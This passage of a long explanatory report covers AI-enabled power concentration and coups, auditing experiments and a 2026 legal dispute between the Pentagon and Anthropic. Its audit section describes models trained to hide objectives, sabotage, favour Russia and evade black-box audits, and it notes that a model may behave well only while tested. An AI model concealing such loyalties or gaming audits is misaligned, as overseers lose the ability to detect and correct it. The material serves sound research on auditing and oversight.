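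A company could also gain this kind of power without intending to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use unreleased AI models internally, describes how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Political power would then shift to whoever controls the systems.

### Concentration without a coup

Later in 2025, Hadshar developed the idea of gradual concentration in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. She thinks a small group could end up making all the important decisions while elections and courts continue as before. The routes she describes are coups, economic change and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together.

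The economic part of the argument resembles the "resource curse" of some oil states, whose rulers rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to please taxpayers. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would depend on those companies and hardly at all on its citizens. Strikes would achieve little because nobody would need the strikers' labor.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar described how this might look in the United States. The parties still nominate candidates, but they rely on AI systems from large technology companies, which favour candidates the companies like. Voters choose whoever offers the best state benefits and are fairly content, because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads.

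Her article includes a fictional example relevant to the proposals for a central project. Around 2030 the government puts all American AI development under a classified council, and the leading company gets three of its nine seats. The company also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give the company 60 percent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and he drops the idea even though he still has all his legal powers. The models are biased in the company's favour, but nobody outside has AI good enough to prove it.

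In this scenario, judges and soldiers would have no obvious moment to refuse, whereas a coup usually involves at least one plainly illegal order. An AI system trained to reject unlawful commands would also have nothing to reject. Hadshar therefore told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties are useful but narrow. She puts more weight on giving legislators, courts and investigative journalists access to frontier AI, and on making companies and governments disclose their capabilities and deals.

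Hadshar's account is harder to test than the prediction of a coup. She admits that people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power. An obvious objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a shift, including most of today's rich and powerful, so they should work together to prevent it. She replies that events may move too fast, that wars and unemployment may distract people, and that large investment returns may buy off elites who could otherwise resist.

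Some of the damage may not require very advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different political regimes and finds that they can erode accountability in any of these regimes. The causes include over-reliance on automation, the merging of large databases and gaps in oversight, and the systems aren't necessarily advanced or even accurate. This finding supports Hadshar's concern about slow decline more than a forecast of robot armies.

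### Who would have to act

Forethought proposes safeguards that depend on different people, several of whom would be giving up power of their own.

| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on legitimate use | AI companies, in their contracts and published rules for AI behaviour; governments, in law and purchasing | All three |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Companies that train the systems; armies and ministries that buy them | Loyalty to one leader |
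| Divided command over military AI | Armed forces, ideally under a statute | Loyalty to one leader |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Companies, by opening their models and records; independent auditors | Secret loyalties |
| Several independent suppliers | Defence ministries | Secret loyalties |
| Shared access to the best systems | Companies; legislatures, courts and agencies, which need staff able to use them | Exclusive access |

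The rules would, for example, bar government AI from serving a party's interests and bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could meet the second rule by putting each group of machines under a different officer, so that a general who wanted to control them all would need many people to agree. It could also require several officials to approve any large operation and let a court veto it. Either method would give people back some of the power to refuse that automation removes, but would slow decisions in a war.

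An army that buys drones from three manufacturers is still vulnerable if all three use the same company's AI to write the software, because a secret loyalty in that AI could compromise all the drones. Forethought therefore wants suppliers to use AI from different projects. This is possible only while several projects are near the frontier, so merging them into one national project would rule it out.

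Shared access conflicts with the need to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and foreign enemies, so the researchers propose varying access by capability. They would share strategic advice with all political parties and usually with the public. Hacking ability would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would get the AI that does AI research, so they could detect any hidden loyalty an executive built into an AI system. Military research would stay restricted, but more than one branch of government would oversee it.

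The researchers would rather avoid a single central project unless other dangers make it necessary. If a government creates one anyway, they want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to be able to sell access to its systems. Hastings-Woodhouse's technical board could stop an unsafe training run, but the researchers' measures are meant for an AI that works exactly as its owner wants.

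### Can AI follow the law?

An AI system that refuses illegal orders cannot simply replace the conscientious official, because the law is often unclear when it matters most. Trump's emergency tariffs were in dispute for a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them. Meanwhile, a law-abiding AI customs system would have had to either collect them or refuse. If it had refused, a machine would have overruled an elected president on a question that divided the Court 6–3. If it had collected them, it would have carried out orders that turned out to be unlawful, as human customs officers did.

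Forethought considers several ways for AI to interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the writers might have secret intentions. It could predict how a court or committee would rule, but then that body could stage a coup. People would ignore a supreme court that claimed absolute power for no good reason, but AI trained to defer to the court would obey it. Or the AI could interpret the text on its own, though someone might then find a loophole. The researchers' main advice is to test systems on an enormous range of odd cases before relying on them. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides the right answer in each case.

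Obeying the law may also be too weak a standard. Planting a secret loyalty isn't necessarily a crime, so developers would need a separate rule against their systems helping with it. AI is also easier to fool than a person who reads the news and talks to colleagues, and a plotter could give it a false account of events. One of the report's more tentative ideas is that autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens, whatever the legal argument, and only human soldiers would deal with an uprising. This would avoid many of these problems, and inspectors could test for it much more easily than for good legal judgement.

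### What audits have found

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a model has aims that its developer, or someone at the developer, has hidden. To test whether investigators could find such an aim, Anthropic researchers in 2025 trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

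According to the trade publication Techzine, the teams' methods included reading the model's internal activity, manipulating its prompts and analysing the data used to fine-tune it. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which failed, could only query the model as an ordinary customer would. One failure doesn't prove that access made the difference, but the result fits Forethought's demand that auditors see much more than customers do.

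Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favoured when discussing policy. An AI investigator had ten guesses for each model. It was right in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent using the best tool, which had a second AI produce many varied prompts. Against the models trained most effectively to conceal their behaviour,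 the average across all tools was only 22 percent.

Tools for reading the models' internals did worse in this test than the best prompting tools, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The investigator often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so better investigators may get more out of these tools. It also had no way to search the training data, so the test doesn't weaken the case for letting auditors see that data. But the case for relying on today's tools for reading a model's internals is weaker than it looked in 2025.

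Auditors do better when a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A human researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because averaging the results of about 2,100 conversations obscured the clear evidence it had recorded against the other two. None of the saboteurs were trained to conceal what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise a test might behave well until the test was over.

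A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that one can escape auditors who can only question the model. Even that loyalty is simpler than the kind Forethought fears, which would have a model serve its master flexibly in any situation. In all these experiments, researchers planted the flaw in models that the auditors could study at leisure. A real culprit might have better AI than the auditors, and might be the executive who decides what they can see. The evidence justifies audits, but it can't guarantee that a model that passes one has no hidden loyalty.

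### Beliefs, rivals and warnings

Davidson's account of how coups succeed comes largely from political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers above all want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. A small minority can therefore defeat a majority that dislikes it, as long as the majority's members don't know how many others feel the same way.

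A plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough if a tenth of the AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis. But a coup that depends on people believing the plotter has won can fail if they doubt it, as the overnight collapse of martial law in South Korea suggests. If the public knew in advance how military AI would behave in a constitutional crisis, and had seen independent tests, a plotter would find it harder to convince anyone that he had won.

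Singh's theory also exposes a gap in the idea of AI that refuses unlawful orders. A coup plotter counts on bystanders, and a robot that refuses to join the coup but doesn't oppose it is one of them. If the robot instead took up arms for its own reading of the constitution, that would be frightening for a different reason. Forethought suggests a hard-wired off-switch under human control, but whoever holds the switch could also turn off robots that are defending against a coup.

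Another objection is that AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to keep them exclusive. The short gap between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones on sale supports this. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed if automated research speeds up progress only a little, and Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up supports that possibility. Forethought replies that executives or officials could still exploit their positions even if several companies were equally capable. This reply is convincing for obedient AI workforces, since a president could buy those from any supplier, but much less so for exclusive access, where the danger depends on a large lead that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

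Warnings of a coup can also do harm. If officials fear that a chief executive will seize power, they would naturally put his company under government control, and the head of government might then have exclusive access to its AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that more oversight of companies could make it easier for an official to seize power. Publicity could also give ambitious people ideas, or prompt each side to try to seize power before the other does. Hadshar suggests using less provocative language and concentrating on work that a would-be dictator can't easily misuse, such as transparency and audits. By that standard, the 2025 report is itself risky to publish, because much of it describes how a coup might happen.

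Forethought argues that safeguards would still help even if a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove them first, because removing them would take time and alert other powerful people. The researchers also argue that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose, and that even powerful people have reason to want protection from their rivals, since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. They expected contracts to be fairly secure because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses tested that expectation within a year.

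### What the Mythos models changed

When the report appeared in April 2025, exclusive access to a dangerous capability was mostly a prediction. About a year later, Anthropic had Claude Mythos and alone decided who could use it. It did so for safety reasons, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted political power.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model first, as Forethought had recommended, but the project did less to divide power. The researchers also wanted several independent parties to monitor how people used such capabilities, and legislators from all major parties to know what the systems could do. No law gave legislators a role in Glasswing.

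Mythos also made it harder to say who could stage a coup. The original report focuses on presidents, generals and executives, who might have sole access to the best AI. Once downloadable models have similar hacking skills, a small group with no official position could use them to cause disruption during a disputed election or a constitutional crisis. Disrupting a country is far short of controlling it, and defenders would have the same tools by then. Still, the quick spread of these skills would increase the number of people who could attempt a coup, even as it reduced the risk of a monopoly.

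The most dramatic scenarios still lack a necessary condition: a plotter can take over an army by hacking only if machines do most of its fighting, and no major army had replaced its soldiers with robots by the end of 2026. Mythos also provided no evidence that a company had planted a secret loyalty or that a government had built a workforce loyal to one person. But it did make access rules matter sooner. Forethought had said that safeguards should be in place by the time AI could meaningfully help with a coup. Mythos was the first model for which it was a serious question whether it could, and it arrived before any legislature had decided who should have access to it.

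## The Pentagon's attempt to compel Anthropic, February to September 2026

The Forethought researchers expected AI companies' contracts to be fairly secure against a government that wanted to change them. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government banned its products from every federal agency.

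### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the relationship had gone well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify and attack a target by itself.

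The two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop them, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a contractor or a leak.

In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

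Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule them out. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people and have Claude use them to profile each person.

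The Pentagon had its own reason to distrust Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

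On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it is too important to go without.

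### What the Defense Production Act allows

The day after the meeting, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He found strengths in the government's position, though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

Title VII of the act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in his 2023 executive order on AI to make companies report on their training of large models, their safety tests and their model weights. The order made it harder for an AI company to argue that the act does not apply to AI. But a reporting requirement leaves companies free to decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

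Title I lets the government issue commands to companies, and Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use it. Title I's priorities power lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers' orders. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, the Pentagon's requests to Claude would run before everyone else's. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.

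Title I also lets the president require any capable company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to rule on how far it goes.

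Whether Title I could have helped Hegseth depends on what he wanted Anthropic to supply. The more likely demand was for the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, because the model wouldn't have to change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both protections. Rozenshtein thought neither side had an easy case, though the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

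The Pentagon might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. Rozenshtein thought this order would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them compel a company to make things it does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to state this power clearly in the law, and did not.

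In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused. The government would have had a better case against Anthropic, because the FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in courts' powers, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies. But forcing Anthropic to retrain its model would raise a free-speech question that the Supreme Court has not settled. If a company's choices in training a model are a form of expression, the government can't easily order the company to express values it rejects.

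### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Rozenshtein's doubts about retraining rest partly on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. In 2022, the Supreme Court relied on it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an ambiguous clause of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal.

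The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum. Trump had read the word "regulate" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as permission to tax imports. An order to retrain Claude would depend on similarly broad language about services and conditions, which Congress wrote with metals and factories in mind. A court could doubt that this language covers rewriting an AI model's values.

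The tariff ruling gives Anthropic only limited help. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Congress also plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry, whereas the emergency law never mentions tariffs. And an order to one company about one product may not be "major" in the way that taxes on most of the country's imports are. The doctrine would be most useful against forced retraining and least useful against an order that only required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers.

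### Why a threat can be enough

Hegseth never had to find out how a court would interpret the act. Refusing an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene within days. Many companies would rather avoid going to court. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations merely because they might have the power to compel it.

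Suppose a company has a government contract worth $200 million and thinks there is a one in ten chance that refusing new terms will cost it $2 billion in other business. That risk adds an expected loss of $200 million, which doubles the expected cost of refusing, even though the government will probably never carry out the threat. A company is under more pressure still when its competitors have already agreed. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

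The threat failed against Anthropic. On 26 February Amodei wrote in a public statement that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, although he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The threat may have worked better on other companies that were watching, but outsiders can't tell, because a company that gives in quietly leaves no court record.

### The ban of 27 February

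At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

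These orders reached far beyond weapons and intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that they would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. A company that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor, even if it supplied the army only with goods such as boots.

Agencies obeyed before the legal paperwork was complete. The government's central purchasing agency suspended access to Claude that day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the security risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing that the two sides were "very close".

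More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. On 9 March it filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that the Senate considered in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
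| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National-security systems | Covered information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
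| Where Anthropic challenged it | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, which alone can review it |

Under either statute, the secretary must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets him forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the government.

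### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government's contradictory positions and rushed process suggested the decision was arbitrary. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by ordinary, lawful means.

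Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 act. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but contractors could not use it on defence contracts.

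Meanwhile, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, and senior White House officials met Amodei about it on 17 April. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

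The government argued that a company that quietly refused the terms would have posed the same risk. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. Nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum also said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

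The memorandum is better evidence of motive than the timing of the ban. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them in the same public statement, so the ban the next day could have been a response to either the refusal or the criticism. The memorandum was a security assessment, but it discussed Anthropic's press coverage, which is much harder to explain if the only concern was a contract term.

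Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, because it could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to the company's undisputed evidence, a model doesn't change once deployed, and Anthropic has no access that would let it alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. In court the government stopped defending the claim about disabling Claude and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that any opaque AI model carries the same risk and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new one.

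As Lin read section 3252, a company that states its terms openly isn't an adversary planning sabotage. Hegseth also hadn't shown that he had considered anything less intrusive, such as ending the contract, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. The statute requires the secretary to discuss the alternatives in his notices to Congress, but the six identical letters he sent to committees didn't. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all business ties with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

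### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported in May that these two judges, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth.

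In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas began by describing how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. The argument over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

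He then read the statute's key verbs in their ordinary senses. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, explains that he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On this reading, Claude fits the definition because Anthropic controls its design in ways that can stop it from doing what a user wants. In Katsas's words, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

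Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out how the judge answered Anthropic's other arguments. Anthropic argued that it cannot reach a deployed model, but he wasn't persuaded, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon can't use an old one forever. He concluded that Hegseth didn't have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before choosing "a clean break". He also concluded that any error in not warning Anthropic was harmless, since the company later received the Pentagon's evidence, replied to it and lost.

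On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but he held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The law blog *Dorf on Law* had already questioned the retaliation claim in March, in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it, and "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's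 demands or risk the same designation.

Katsas has a good textual argument, because Congress already had the narrower definition in section 3252 when it wrote the 2018 act, and it changed "an adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate". He could therefore say that he did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252. But all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so under his interpretation all of them could fit the definition, and the secretary would choose which ones to exclude. The secretary would still have to find the exclusion necessary, but the judges gave him considerable deference on that finding.

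The decision also blurs Rozenshtein's distinction between a contract and a model. Hegseth had demanded only a change to the contract, but the court relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Anthropic could have signed the "all lawful uses" clause and still posed the kind of risk the court described. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms.

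Lin and Katsas looked at much the same events but disagreed about what had caused the government's response. The statutes' different wording can't explain their disagreement over free speech, because the same constitutional protection applies to both designations. They also differed on whether the Pentagon had needed to act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin relied on an 18 August D.C. Circuit ruling on Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. She read the ruling as requiring the government to give notice before applying such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

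### Since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary and argued that Congress's account of the threats it had in mind suggests a different reading.

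The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

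The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no one used it on a defence project.

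### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over its lawful military uses.

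Supplier restrictions on military use are a serious concern in practice. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company to request an exception to its restrictions. An officer facing a missile attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. If each supplier had its own rules, commanders might not know which ones applied to the system they were using.

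But the Pentagon's authority over military operations gives it a reason to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many. That authority doesn't by itself give the Pentagon the right to make a particular company sell on its terms. The case for compelling Anthropic would be stronger if it were the only company that could supply what the Pentagon needed, which is one reason the number of frontier developers matters.

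The phrase "any lawful use" also restricts the government less than it seems to, because the executive often decides what is lawful long before a court does. The National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records for years under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that an appeals court later rejected. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have had no contractual grounds to object, and might not have known how the agency was using its product.

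Anthropic's supporters also make a democratic argument. Legislators need to know where AI models fail, and the companies that build them know more about this than almost anyone else. If a company that explains those limits in public can be given a security label that drives away its customers, other companies will keep quiet. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington.

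To protect its control over military operations, the Pentagon only needed to stop relying on Claude and make sure that contractors didn't build it into weapons or intelligence systems. Stopping an arts agency from using Claude and ordering a boot supplier to replace its chatbot were unnecessary for that purpose and mainly made an example of Anthropic, so Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for the wider ban. It is harder to judge whether the narrower exclusion from defence systems was retaliatory, because a military customer has a legitimate reason to avoid a product it doesn't trust, even if it has explained its distrust badly.

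Oversight worked to some extent, since both courts published their reasons and the government made its records on the case public. But agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, while the injunction took four weeks and Lin's final ruling took six months. Anthropic could afford to wait, and its record share sale went ahead that November despite the designation. A small supplier that depended on defence contracts might have gone bankrupt before a judge ruled.

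Rozenshtein thinks Congress, rather than Hegseth or Amodei, should have set the rules for military AI. If it had limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, he argues, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act would never have arisen. The rule that started the dispute came from a secretary's memorandum, which his successor could reverse without a vote. A statute could bind every supplier and every administration, and legislators would have to defend it to voters. They might well permit uses that Anthropic rejects, and the company would then have to decide whether to remain a supplier.

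## Export controls on released AI models, June 2026

Congress had set no rules for releasing dangerous AI models. After Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking capabilities in the spring of 2026, the White House drafted an executive order on such releases, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Ten days later, his commerce secretary sent Anthropic an unpublished letter invoking a different power, and the company then switched off its two newest models worldwide.

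### The executive order of 2 June

The first version of the order was already mild. According to Fortune (2026), companies could have volunteered their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

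Trump called off the signing of his AI executive order a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. An industry source also raised practical doubts, such as whether lending a model to the government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the draft, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

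Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The main change was cutting the period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although press reports described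 them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' head start can last, so a model might never reach the public.

Sacks also got a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Legally, the clause only prevents officials from treating the order itself as a source of licensing power, though it may look like a promise that companies won't need permission. Another clause preserves every power that departments already have by law, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

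### How a bar on foreigners became a shutdown

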